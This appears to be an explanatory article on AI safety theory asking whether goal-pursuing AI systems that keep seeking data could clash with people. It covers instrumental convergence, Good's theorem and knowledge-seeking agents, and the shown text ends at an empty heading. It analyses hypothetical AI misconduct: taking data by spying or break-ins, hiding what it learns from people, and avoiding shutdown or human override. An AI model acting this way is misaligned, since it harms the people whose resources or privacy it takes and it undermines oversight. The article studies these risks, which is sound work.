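# Could AI systems that keep seeking more data come into conflict with people?

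## The argument and its six premises

An AI system that pursues a goal might keep gathering data for as long as data helped. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that this alone could bring the system into conflict with people, even if nobody gave it a hostile purpose. They reason that more data improves performance at almost any goal, and that gathering it takes sensors, storage, computers and access to places and files. A system that selects its actions by their results would keep acquiring these, and sooner or later it would compete with people for them.

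Suppose a company instructs an AI system to forecast rainfall as accurately as possible, and lets it spend money and operate machines. It starts with forty years of records and the readings of a few hundred weather stations. Its forecasts are good but sometimes wrong. One more station, in a valley that has none, would reduce the error slightly. So would old ships' logs, the air-pressure readings that millions of phones take, and a larger computer to run a finer model of the atmosphere. After each improvement there is another to make, because the instruction "as accurately as possible" contains no stopping point. Most of the improvements are harmless, and the company would probably approve the first few without much thought. But the sites for new stations belong to somebody, the owners of the phones may not want to share their readings, and other people have uses for the electricity that the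 larger computer would need.

*Oracle AI*, an entry on the internet forum LessWrong, describes a related but more extreme case. An "oracle" is a system that only answers questions, usually from an isolated computer. The entry suggests such a system might determine that it could answer more accurately by turning all the matter outside its computer into computing hardware.

### Goals and utility

An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well it predicts they will serve a goal. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works inside, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies much the same one to neural networks, hand-written rules and evolved programs. A weather model that turns this morning's readings into tomorrow's forecast is not an optimiser, because it doesn't compare courses of action. The rainfall system is an optimiser because it compares buying a station with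 renting a computer and picks whichever it predicts will improve its forecasts more.

Accuracy is that system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The station is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because a station helps with accuracy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information and resources among the instrumental goals that writers have proposed for a very wide range of final goals.

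To compare actions whose results are uncertain, theorists give the system a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how well it meets the final goal. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose the rainfall system's utility is the percentage of days it gets right, which is now 80. A new station has a 90% chance of raising this to 82 and a 10% chance of changing nothing, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 80 = 81.8. A larger computer would certainly raise it to 81, so the system builds the station instead. As Tarsney points out, it is a substantive assumption that an agent maximises expected utility, but it concerns how the agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are.

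### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Discussions of this argument often call a system's goals, or its demand for data, "unbounded", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that utility has no maximum, so a better outcome is always conceivable. It can mean that the marginal value of data, which is the value one more unit adds, never reaches zero. Or it can mean that the system always demands more data at the price it actually pays. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, writes of "fairly unbounded" final goals, but he also describes "unlimited resource acquisition" by an agent whose only goal is the limited one of making 32 paperclips.

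None of the three claims implies either of the others, as four small cases show.

| Case | Utility has no maximum | Marginal value of data never reaches zero | Demand never stops at the price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program earns a point for each digit of pi, for ever, on one fixed computer | Yes | No | No |
| A forecaster's error is 1/n after n records, and every record has the same price | No | Yes | No |
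| The same forecaster gets its records free | No | Yes | Yes |
| A robot earns one point for a clean room; its camera records unless the robot takes the trouble to switch it off, and the footage no longer helps | No | No | Yes |

The pi program can always add another digit, but observing the world would not help it do so. The forecaster's utility has an upper limit, at an error of zero, which it can approach but never reach. Its hundredth record lowers the error from 1/99 to 1/100, or by about 0.000101, and the next would lower it by about 0.000099. If a record costs as much as an improvement of 0.0001 is worth, the forecaster buys its hundredth record and then stops, although another would still reduce the error. If records are free, it has no reason to stop. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar pattern for a system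 whose goal is to keep a button pressed: the energy of one more star always makes success slightly more probable, but the probability can never exceed 1.

The robot's case is odder, and it works only because stopping would be worse for the robot than continuing to collect data. Prices matter in the other cases too. If a system keeps buying records forever at a price that never falls, each record must be worth more to it than that price. At a penny each, a million records must be worth more than ten thousand pounds to the system, and a billion more than ten million, so its utility can have no upper limit. The three meanings differ when data is free or its price keeps falling.

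### Developer, training process and trained system

People often say that AI has an enormous appetite for data. They may mean the developer (the company or laboratory that collects the data), the training process (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples), or the trained system, together with any tools its users have connected to it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, for instance, describes today's algorithms as "very data hungry" when discussing how many recorded examples of each job would be needed to automate the economy. The phrase here means that training requires a great many examples to reach a given standard. An ordinary training run on a fixed dataset has no step for finding more data. The developer does that for its own reasons, and if a newspaper objects to a company copying its archive, the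 dispute is between two groups of people.

A trained system also may not adopt the objective it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end as before, because it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. Similarly, training a system to reduce forecasting error might produce a system with that goal, a related goal, or no goal at all.

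*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) aims for the last of these. It proposes a forecaster whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions. The forecasts it makes in use never feed back into its training, so training cannot favour forecasts for their effects on the world. If the design works, the trained system will not seek data, even though its training consumes data. Conversely, a developer could train a system on a modest dataset, then give it a goal and a budget, which the system might spend on data.

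The argument about conflict assumes that the trained system is an optimiser that seeks data for its own goal. A greedy developer or a wasteful training method is not enough to make it one.

### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The system pursues a lasting goal that reaches beyond its task.
2. More data always serves that goal.
3. The gain from more data goes on exceeding the cost.
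4. Getting the data takes things that people need, or acts to which they object.
5. Taking is better for the system than agreeing.
6. The system is able to take.

Premise 1 excludes a forecaster whose only aim is to produce Tuesday's forecast. A weather station that opens next spring is useless to such a system, however much it would improve later forecasts. The rainfall system in the example meets the premise only if its goal covers forecasts for years to come and affects what it does between them.

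Premises 2 and 3 correspond to two of the meanings of "unbounded". Premise 2 is that the marginal value of data never reaches zero. Premise 3 is that demand never stops, even after accounting for everything the system spends or risks to get more data: money, electricity, storage, time spent sorting records, and the chance that people notice and switch it off. None of the premises requires a utility with no maximum. The argument needs premise 3 to hold only until the system has used up the data that nobody minds it having.

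Premise 4 covers two situations. If the system draws electricity that a town needs, it takes a rival good, which is something that one party's use denies to another. If it copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital still has them, and the objection is to the copying. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, means both kinds of act when he writes that systems would be motivated to acquire information by "trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

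Trading is on that list, and a system that wants phone readings could pay for them, so the argument needs premise 5. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the premise its usual form. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent trades and cooperates only as long as this brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means. Premise 6 is that the system has the means to take them, whether by force, by deception or by breaking into computers.

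The first three premises imply that a system will keep acquiring data. The fourth sets its interests against those of people, and the last two imply that it will act on those interests by taking what it seeks. If any premise is false of a given system, that system will not come into conflict with people in this way, though it may in others. The premises are not independent, because a system that can take what it seeks without resistance also gives up less to get data. Whatever makes premise 6 true therefore tends to help make premise 3 true as well.

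### Where the argument comes from

The oldest widely circulated version of the argument involves a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, relying on a 2010 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, says only that the idea possibly originated with him. The machine would need matter and energy for computing, but it has no evident need for data, since a proof does not rest on observations of the world.

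Steve Omohundro turned the thought into a general claim about AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One was to acquire resources. In his talk on the paper that March, he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. By 2013 he had added that the robot would need money for chess books and tutors. He had also added the passage on spying and sensors, which is probably the closest early statement of the argument about data.

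Bostrom gave the general claim its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. He counted resources and many kinds of information among these goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The same caution applies to an "appetite" for data. How much the thesis establishes is still in dispute. Tarsney defends a limited version, while Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the leading arguments for a strong one.

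Thorstad criticizes a different six-premise argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its first three premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that agents with the right goals will be much harder to make than agents that merely look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some of the faulty agents will seek power over people, that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be a catastrophe. The argument about data starts with one particular thing a system might seek and ends at conflict with people, which could be as small as a dispute over a town's electricity.

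## Why information is useful for almost any goal

A theorem supports premise 2 of the argument, that more data always serves the system's goal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. An ideal agent here is one that maximises expected utility, revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, and knows it will still have the same goal when it acts. Information is free if getting it uses up nothing and changes nothing except what the agent knows.

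A particular observation can still do harm, as when a faulty reading leads a forecaster to drop a correct forecast. Good's theorem is about the average over everything the observation might show, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns before looking.

### Choosing after seeing

Suppose an agent doesn't know which state s the world is in. If it has to choose now, it takes the action with the highest expected utility. Call that action a*. Its value is

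V(before) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a*, s)

If the agent can first make an observation, it can pick the best action for each possible result e:

V(after) = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

After seeing any result e, the agent can still choose a*, so the best action at that point has at least as high an expected utility as a*. An agent that took a* after every result would be ignoring the observation, and its expected utility would be V(before). Choosing the best action after each result does at least as well, so V(after) is at least as large as V(before).

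Suppose the rainfall system from the earlier example scores 1 point for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, and tomorrow will be wet with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. Without more information, the system forecasts rain, and its expected score is 0.60. A new station then offers a reading that is correct 80% of the time, whether the day is wet or dry. The probability of a wet day and a correct reading is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of a dry day and a correct reading is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the system forecasts whatever the station indicates, its expected score is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The reading therefore raises the expected score by 0.20, and a second station of the same kind would add much less.

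Tarsney reaches the same conclusion by counting plans. Free information adds to the plans a system can choose from and removes none. Without the station, the system can always forecast rain, with a 60% chance of being right, or always forecast a dry day, with a 40% chance. With the station, it can still do either, and it can also follow the reading (80%) or forecast the opposite (20%).

Information can also leave the expected result unchanged, though. Suppose the station is right only 55% of the time. The probability that the day is wet and the station wrongly indicates dry is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, while the probability that the day is dry and the station correctly indicates dry is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. Rain is therefore still more likely after a dry reading, so the system would forecast rain whatever the station indicated and would still expect 0.60. The readings carry some information about the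 weather, but they have no value here because they can't change the decision. Good's proof is therefore not enough to establish premise 2, which also requires a supply of data that can keep changing what the system does.

The proof holds whatever U measures, so it applies to a chess player, a forecaster and a maker of paperclips. This is the best reason to expect systems with very different goals to have a use for information. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue informally that agents with more foresight and factual knowledge are usually better placed to get what they want, although this helps little if the goal is to do nothing. Which facts help depends on the goal. The chess player gains from its opponent's old games but not from data on rainfall in a distant valley. The theorem doesn't pick out any one body of data that every system would seek.

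### Where the theorem fails

Information isn't worth getting if the money, time or risk involved outweighs the benefit, which is 0.20 points for the reading in the example. Tarsney concedes that information is almost never free, but he thinks the theorem is still informative, just as results about infinitely repeated games are informative even though no real game goes on forever.

Information can also leave an agent worse off when others react to what the agent knows. Suppose two farmers have a field each, and hail will destroy exactly one of the two crops. The surviving crop will yield 100 sacks, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he ends up with. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07. Now suppose one of them gets a free and perfect forecast, and the other knows it. The other farmer will refuse to share, because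 his neighbour would agree only if the forecast showed hail hitting the neighbour's field. Each farmer then has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, so the forecast has lowered the expected utility of both from 7.07 to 5.

If the farmer can get the forecast secretly, he does better than in either case. He agrees to share when the hail will hit his own crop and makes an excuse when it won't, which gives him an expected utility of 8.54. The reactions of others can therefore give an agent a reason to hide what it learns rather than avoid learning it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related exception for goals, in which an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with it more easily. By the same logic, a system might agree not to look at certain data if others could check that it kept its word.

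An agent that gives extra weight to bad results can turn down free information too. Suppose it values a gamble by starting from the worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. It can take a certain 0.6 points, or make a guess that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A free test comes out favourable half the time, and the guess then has an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise the guess is certain to be wrong. After a favourable result, the agent values the guess at 0.8² = 0.64 and prefers it to the certain 0.6. Before the test, it can plan to guess if the result is favourable and take the 0.6 otherwise. This plan gives 0 with probability 0.1, 0.6 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4, which the agent values at 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.55. It therefore prefers to take the certain 0.6 without testing.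 An agent that maximised expected utility would value the same plan at 0.7 and take the test.

Imprecise beliefs can also lead an agent to avoid information. An agent has imprecise beliefs if it gives an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose such an agent judges every bet by the least favourable probability in its range. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and an unfamiliar lamp independently lights up red or green, with a chance of red that could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will stake 0.4 points on a bet that returns 1 point on heads, since heads has a probability of exactly 0.5. Then an informant offers to tell it whether the coin and the lamp "match", meaning heads with red or tails with green. If they match, heads becomes as probable as red was, and if they don't, as probable as green was. Either probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so after either answer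 the agent would refuse a bet that it now considers good. By its own reckoning, it should therefore avoid hearing the answer.

These exceptions are real but fairly narrow. Both agents would accept a free report that resolved all their uncertainty, and they avoid partial information only in some choices. It is uncertain how closely any AI system will resemble Good's ideal agent. Some theorists argue that training will eliminate systems that do not maximise expected utility, because such systems accept series of bets that guarantee a loss, but Tarsney is sceptical. We also can't assume that a system's goal will stay the same. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

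### What a better predictor needs

Good's theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) offers one reason to think that data might matter more to a capable system than other improvements. The paper argues against an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. It starts from a model of Bostrom's, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

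Benthall therefore asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since he considers prediction a part of every kind of intelligence. He models a predictor by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after the data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

In the rainfall example, H is rain tomorrow and D is a wet reading from the good station, so the probability of rain tomorrow given that reading is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.56, or about 0.86. A system can improve this kind of calculation in four ways.

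| Factor | In the rainfall example | Limit on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Computational accuracy | Getting 0.86 and not some rough approximation | An exact calculation |
| Speed | Getting it before the forecast is due | The hardware |
| Prior | The 0.6 from which the system starts | The true prior; without evidence, a change for the better is luck |
| Data | The station's reading | None |

Only data has no limit. A system can't get more data just by rewriting itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is meant to predict, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone won't produce an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should focus on policy for data access and storage.

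His argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI system could improve itself indefinitely just by thinking, but it offers little reassurance about conflict with people. To predict better, he says, a system would "need foremost to acquire faster hardware and better data". It would have to get both from the outside world, which would give it more reason to interfere with people than if it could improve by thinking alone.

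An unlimited amount of data need not bring unlimited benefit, however. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin does not help predict the next one. Benthall also warns that more data is not the same as better data, because a biased sample can make predictions worse. If most of the phones that supply the rainfall system with air-pressure readings are in towns, its forecasts for the hills might get worse as it collects more readings. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which uses the agent's own probabilities. A system that hasn't noticed the bias will expect each new batch to help and will keep collecting data. Conflict could therefore arise even over data that is of no real use.

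Some of the most widely useful data is about people, since people affect the success of most large projects. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. Customers use it to get news and order food, and they play chess and talk with it. From these interactions, the company's central AI server learns who their friends and business contacts are, who influences whom, and how an idea or a product will spread. Its model of society is far too complicated for anyone to understand, so engineers can't design in detailed precautions like those they give a self-driving car. The chief executive then gives up and tells the server to maximise profits. Hibbard expects such a system to commit harmful acts whenever it can calculate how to avoid the legal consequences.

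A system like that treats a customer's secret as one more observation. The formula for V(after) has no term for whether somebody minds being observed. A person's objection affects the system's choice only if U gives weight to privacy, or if the person can act on the objection, such as by throwing the companion away. In the second case, as with the farmer and his forecast, the system may do best by keeping the person from finding out.

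### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad separates the premise, that these things would help, from the conclusion, that many agents would try to get them. He calls the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, most people leave their colleagues' private letters alone, even though they could make some use of them.

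Thorstad's main target is a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that this would take more than slightly wrong goals. A system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighed the loss. A conflict over data could arise from a smaller error. For example, a system that gave privacy slightly too little weight might copy a hospital's records, which would be a conflict even if it weren't a catastrophe.

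Thorstad discusses an example from Stuart Russell that involves seeking data. A superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature in hours, thinks of millions of untested compounds, and within weeks has induced tumours in every living person so that it can run its trials faster. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that he describes as far from the best. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked about infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He infers that a system able to understand human values is much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. This is a fair answer to the worry that a superintelligence would take instructions absurdly literally. But a reply in conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do over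 weeks of work with tools and a budget, and copying a file is much less obviously wrong than giving people cancer.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to pursue it because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. If a system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to enhance its own cognition would be irrational because it would delay the milk. People sometimes reply that the drawbacks will be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the system's desires, and the thesis was meant to hold without such knowledge.

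He then imagines picking the system's desires at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. He still finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the system's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Of the items he tests, cognitive enhancement is the closest to acquiring data. The biases he does find are slight. He counts one of n options as favoured if the system's probability of choosing it is above 1/n, so a favoured option may still have a probability well below one half.

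This is compatible with Good's theorem, which compares the same choice with and without free information. Getting data is an action with drawbacks and consequences of its own. Gallow jokes that if power is defined as a cost-free ability, it is valuable only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are. The comparison doesn't quite fit free information, because for most goals an agent has no reason to give up anything for candles, whereas the rainfall system would give up anything less than 0.20 points for its reading. Tarsney argues more generally that an agent will take a small enough risk to reach a position that would improve its options in every direction. So agents will pursue useful information as long as they don't have to give up or risk too much to get it.

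How much an option is worth to an agent depends on the agent's goal. In an example adapted from a proof by Tarsney, an agent can subscribe to one of two services. The first lets it rule out any one of four outcomes, leaving the other three equally probable. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If one outcome is a disaster for the agent (utility 0) and the rest are fine (utility 1), its expected utility is 1 with the first service and 5/6 with the second. If one outcome has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, its expected utility is 1/3 with the first service and 1/2 with the second. A general ranking of power therefore can't settle which service an agent will choose when its goal is unknown. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because nearly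 every goal favours being able to bring about almost any outcome. He thinks it may predict little in a world of many strong competitors, where reaching for power is risky and closes off other options.

### Which goals, and how many

Several formal arguments for convergence rely on counting goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) considered every way of rearranging a set of rewards among the states of the world. They proved that an action leading to a region with more options is the best choice in at least as many of these arrangements as an action leading to one with fewer. In a simplified case, a robot can either shut down, which is a single state, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these three states in every possible order, the 3 is inside the room in two thirds of the orders, so entering is the best choice that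 often. Turner and colleagues conclude that most such agents would avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a hundred connected states in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep, and which it can never leave. By the same count, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 98% of the time. If most agents would go there, engineers have an easy remedy. But if a sensible agent would see that the hundred states are much alike, the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. He adds that a shuffled set of values may not be one that an agent could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is not just luck that these values aren't reversed.

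The objection is a good one against arguments that count goals, and it weakens any claim that most possible goals would lead a system to take data from people. It doesn't affect Good's theorem, which doesn't count goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends a related claim, that people's power to override a system is a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. In reply to Gallow, the paper derives the direction of this effect from premises about the system's persistence, without any distribution over goals, and concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. The direction of information's effect can also be derived without such a distribution, and its size is also an open question. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts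 support a dangerous form of convergence. In Good's theorem, at least, promoting a goal has a definite meaning, which is to raise expected utility.

Bales and colleagues observe that safety will depend on the goals that future systems have, and that training, technical limits and human intentions will constrain these goals. This somewhat weakens the thesis, but it also weakens Gallow's negative results, because he assumes that desires are random. A company that builds a forecaster chooses the system's goal deliberately, and forecasting is one of the goals that data helps with most.

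Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligent systems do not have a single overriding goal. Evolution has given animals many separate mechanisms, such as hunger, pain and fear, which respond to different circumstances and keep each other in check. He argues that language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing, and that at each step they choose what is plausible in context. A model asked to design a paperclip factory will therefore never propose human flesh as a raw material. If a developer did force one goal on a system, he thinks it would face more possibilities than it could handle. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would first have to list them, and the list would be endless, including hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots and sunspots.

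The last step of Heylighen's objection claims too much. No system can list every obstacle, but the rainfall system only has to notice that one more station would help and that the landowner is in the way. A system with a mixture of goals also still needs information. In Heylighen's own examples, a thirsty animal travels far to find a water hole, and the sound of a cracking twig can turn an approach into an escape. Creatures with many goals gather information all the time, but they eventually stop because hunger or fear outweighs the wish to know more. His objection therefore doesn't show that data isn't useful, though it does count against the idea that a system would pursue data at the expense of everything else.

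The people who build future systems will partly determine whether they are mixtures of this kind. Bales and colleagues report Joe Carlsmith's argument that systems which competently pursue goals will be very useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. Eric Drexler thinks that developers can and should make advanced AI without goals of that sort. If he is right, more data could still improve such a system's answers, but people would decide whether to collect it.

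## Systems whose goal is information itself

The weather station that is right only 55% of the time was worthless to the rainfall system because its readings could never change the forecast. An agent whose final goal is information would still seek its readings. On average, one reading reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow's weather by about 0.007 bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. That small gain is enough because the agent doesn't need a use for what it learns. If premise 2, that more data always serves the system's goal, is true of any system, we would expect it to be true of this agent.

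*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent of this kind as an alternative to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent, reward-seeking agent. AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its task by giving rewards, and it sometimes settles into poor behaviour. Orseau's agent has no teacher because its goal is to explore its entire world in the best possible way. Orseau places it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Unlike Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, a knowledge-seeking agent also chooses what to do next.

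### Entropy and information gain

There are two main versions of the agent, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give formulas for both. The agent has a list of hypotheses about how its world works. Each hypothesis h has a weight w(h), which is its probability given everything the agent has seen so far. A plan π fixes what the agent will do after any series of observations. P(o | h, π) is the probability that the agent will see the series o before the end of its lifetime if h is true and it follows π. Averaging over the hypotheses gives the agent's own forecast of what it will see:

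M(o | π) = Σₕ w(h) × P(o | h, π)

In this slightly simplified notation, the entropy-seeking agent picks the plan with the highest value of

V_entropy(π) = Σₒ M(o | π) × log₂ [1 / M(o | π)]

The logarithm measures surprise in bits. An observation that the agent thought had a probability of 1/2 counts for 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 counts for 3. The agent therefore chooses whatever it expects to surprise it most. The information-seeking agent maximises a different quantity:

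V_information(π) = Σₕ w(h) × Σₒ P(o | h, π) × log₂ [P(o | h, π) / M(o | π)]

The logarithm here is of the ratio between the forecast that assumes h is true and the agent's own forecast. If every hypothesis gives the same forecast, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the plan has no value, however unpredictable its results are.

The first quantity exceeds the second by the noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) also distinguishes uncertainty in the agent's beliefs from noise in its environment.

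Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of eight valves leaks, and each is equally likely. It can shut four of them and check whether the leak stops. It can run the same test with a gauge that is right 90% of the time. It can also toss a coin or roll a die.

| Action | Value to the entropy-seeking agent (bits) | Noise (bits) | Value to the information-seeking agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test four valves, good gauge | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
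| Test four valves, faulty gauge | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Toss a coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.00 |

The entropy-seeking agent would roll the die instead of looking for the leak, and it would keep rolling forever because the millionth roll is as unpredictable as the first. The information-seeking agent would ignore the die. In a world without noise, the two agents would seek the same things, because anything they couldn't predict must be something they didn't know.

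Entropy can mislead an agent even where chance doesn't affect what it sees. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely worlds in which the agent may see a 0, see a 1, or see nothing because the world has ended. One action gives a 10% chance of an observation that would reveal which world the agent is in, and the other gives a 50% chance of a 0 that would reveal nothing. If the agent applies the entropy formula without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, it values the useful action at 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5, so it chooses the useless one.

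The usual repair is to rescale, which makes the useful action worth 1 bit and the useless one 0. The agent then chooses the useful action, but it does so because the formula now leaves out the 90% chance that the world will end if it takes that action. Leaving this out would be dangerous in a real system.

### How much there is to learn

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version and showed that it doesn't count noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. AIXI, by contrast, may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

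An agent of this kind can run out of things to learn. The entropy of its beliefs is

Ent(w) = Σₕ w(h) × log₂ [1 / w(h)]

and its information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. With eight equally likely valves the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three good tests, each of which halves the number of suspects, bring it to zero. A robot that checks the valves one by one gains only about 0.54 bits on average from its first check, and it may need seven checks, but it also gains 3 bits in all. Entropy can't fall below zero, so no plan can have an expected total gain above the entropy that the agent starts with.

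A single observation can have a negative information gain. If the agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and then sees something that makes them equally likely, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. But the expected gain is never negative, so the agent has no reason to avoid evidence that might make it less certain.

Once the robot knows which valve leaks, no further action has any value to it. An agent whose only goal is information can therefore be fully satisfied, and from then on premise 2 is false of it. Whether and when this happens depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If the robot also didn't know which of four sizes the leak was, and all combinations of valve and size were equally likely, the most it could learn would be 5 bits.

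The ceiling can also be infinite. Suppose the agent wants to know the exact bias of a coin, which could be any number from 0 to 1. After many tosses, doubling the number of tosses adds about half a bit of information, whether the agent goes from a thousand to two thousand or from a million to two million. The agent never finishes, even though it has only one coin to study and each toss adds less information than the one before.

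Orseau and colleagues were most interested in an agent that considers every computable world, including those that involve chance. Its starting beliefs are the "universal prior", which gives a world h the weight 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have finite entropy. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give an entropy of 2 bits. But the universal prior leaves so much weight on complicated worlds that its entropy is infinite, so it sets no limit on how much information the agent can expect to gain. Plans may then have infinite value over an unlimited future, and the agent could have no way to choose between them. Theorists avoid this by giving less weight to later information or, as Leike and Hutter do, by counting information only up to the end of a finite lifetime.

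The agent can learn only a finite amount of information in any particular world, even though the entropy is infinite. The agent's forecast M is an average that includes the true world's forecast with weight 2^(−K). M can therefore never be smaller than 2^(−K) times that forecast, so the logarithm in V_information can never exceed K. If the shortest description of the agent's world is 1,000 bits long, the agent can expect to learn at most 1,000 bits, however long it lives. The average over all worlds is infinite only because some possible worlds are enormously complicated. The agent doesn't know in advance how complicated its own world is, so it may keep seeking information long after it has learned nearly everything.

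No computer could run these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approach nearly optimal behaviour by making a series of guesses that eventually settles, but nobody could tell when it had settled. These results apply to ideal agents, and a real system with limited memory might stop seeking information much sooner or seek information that an ideal agent would ignore.

### Traps

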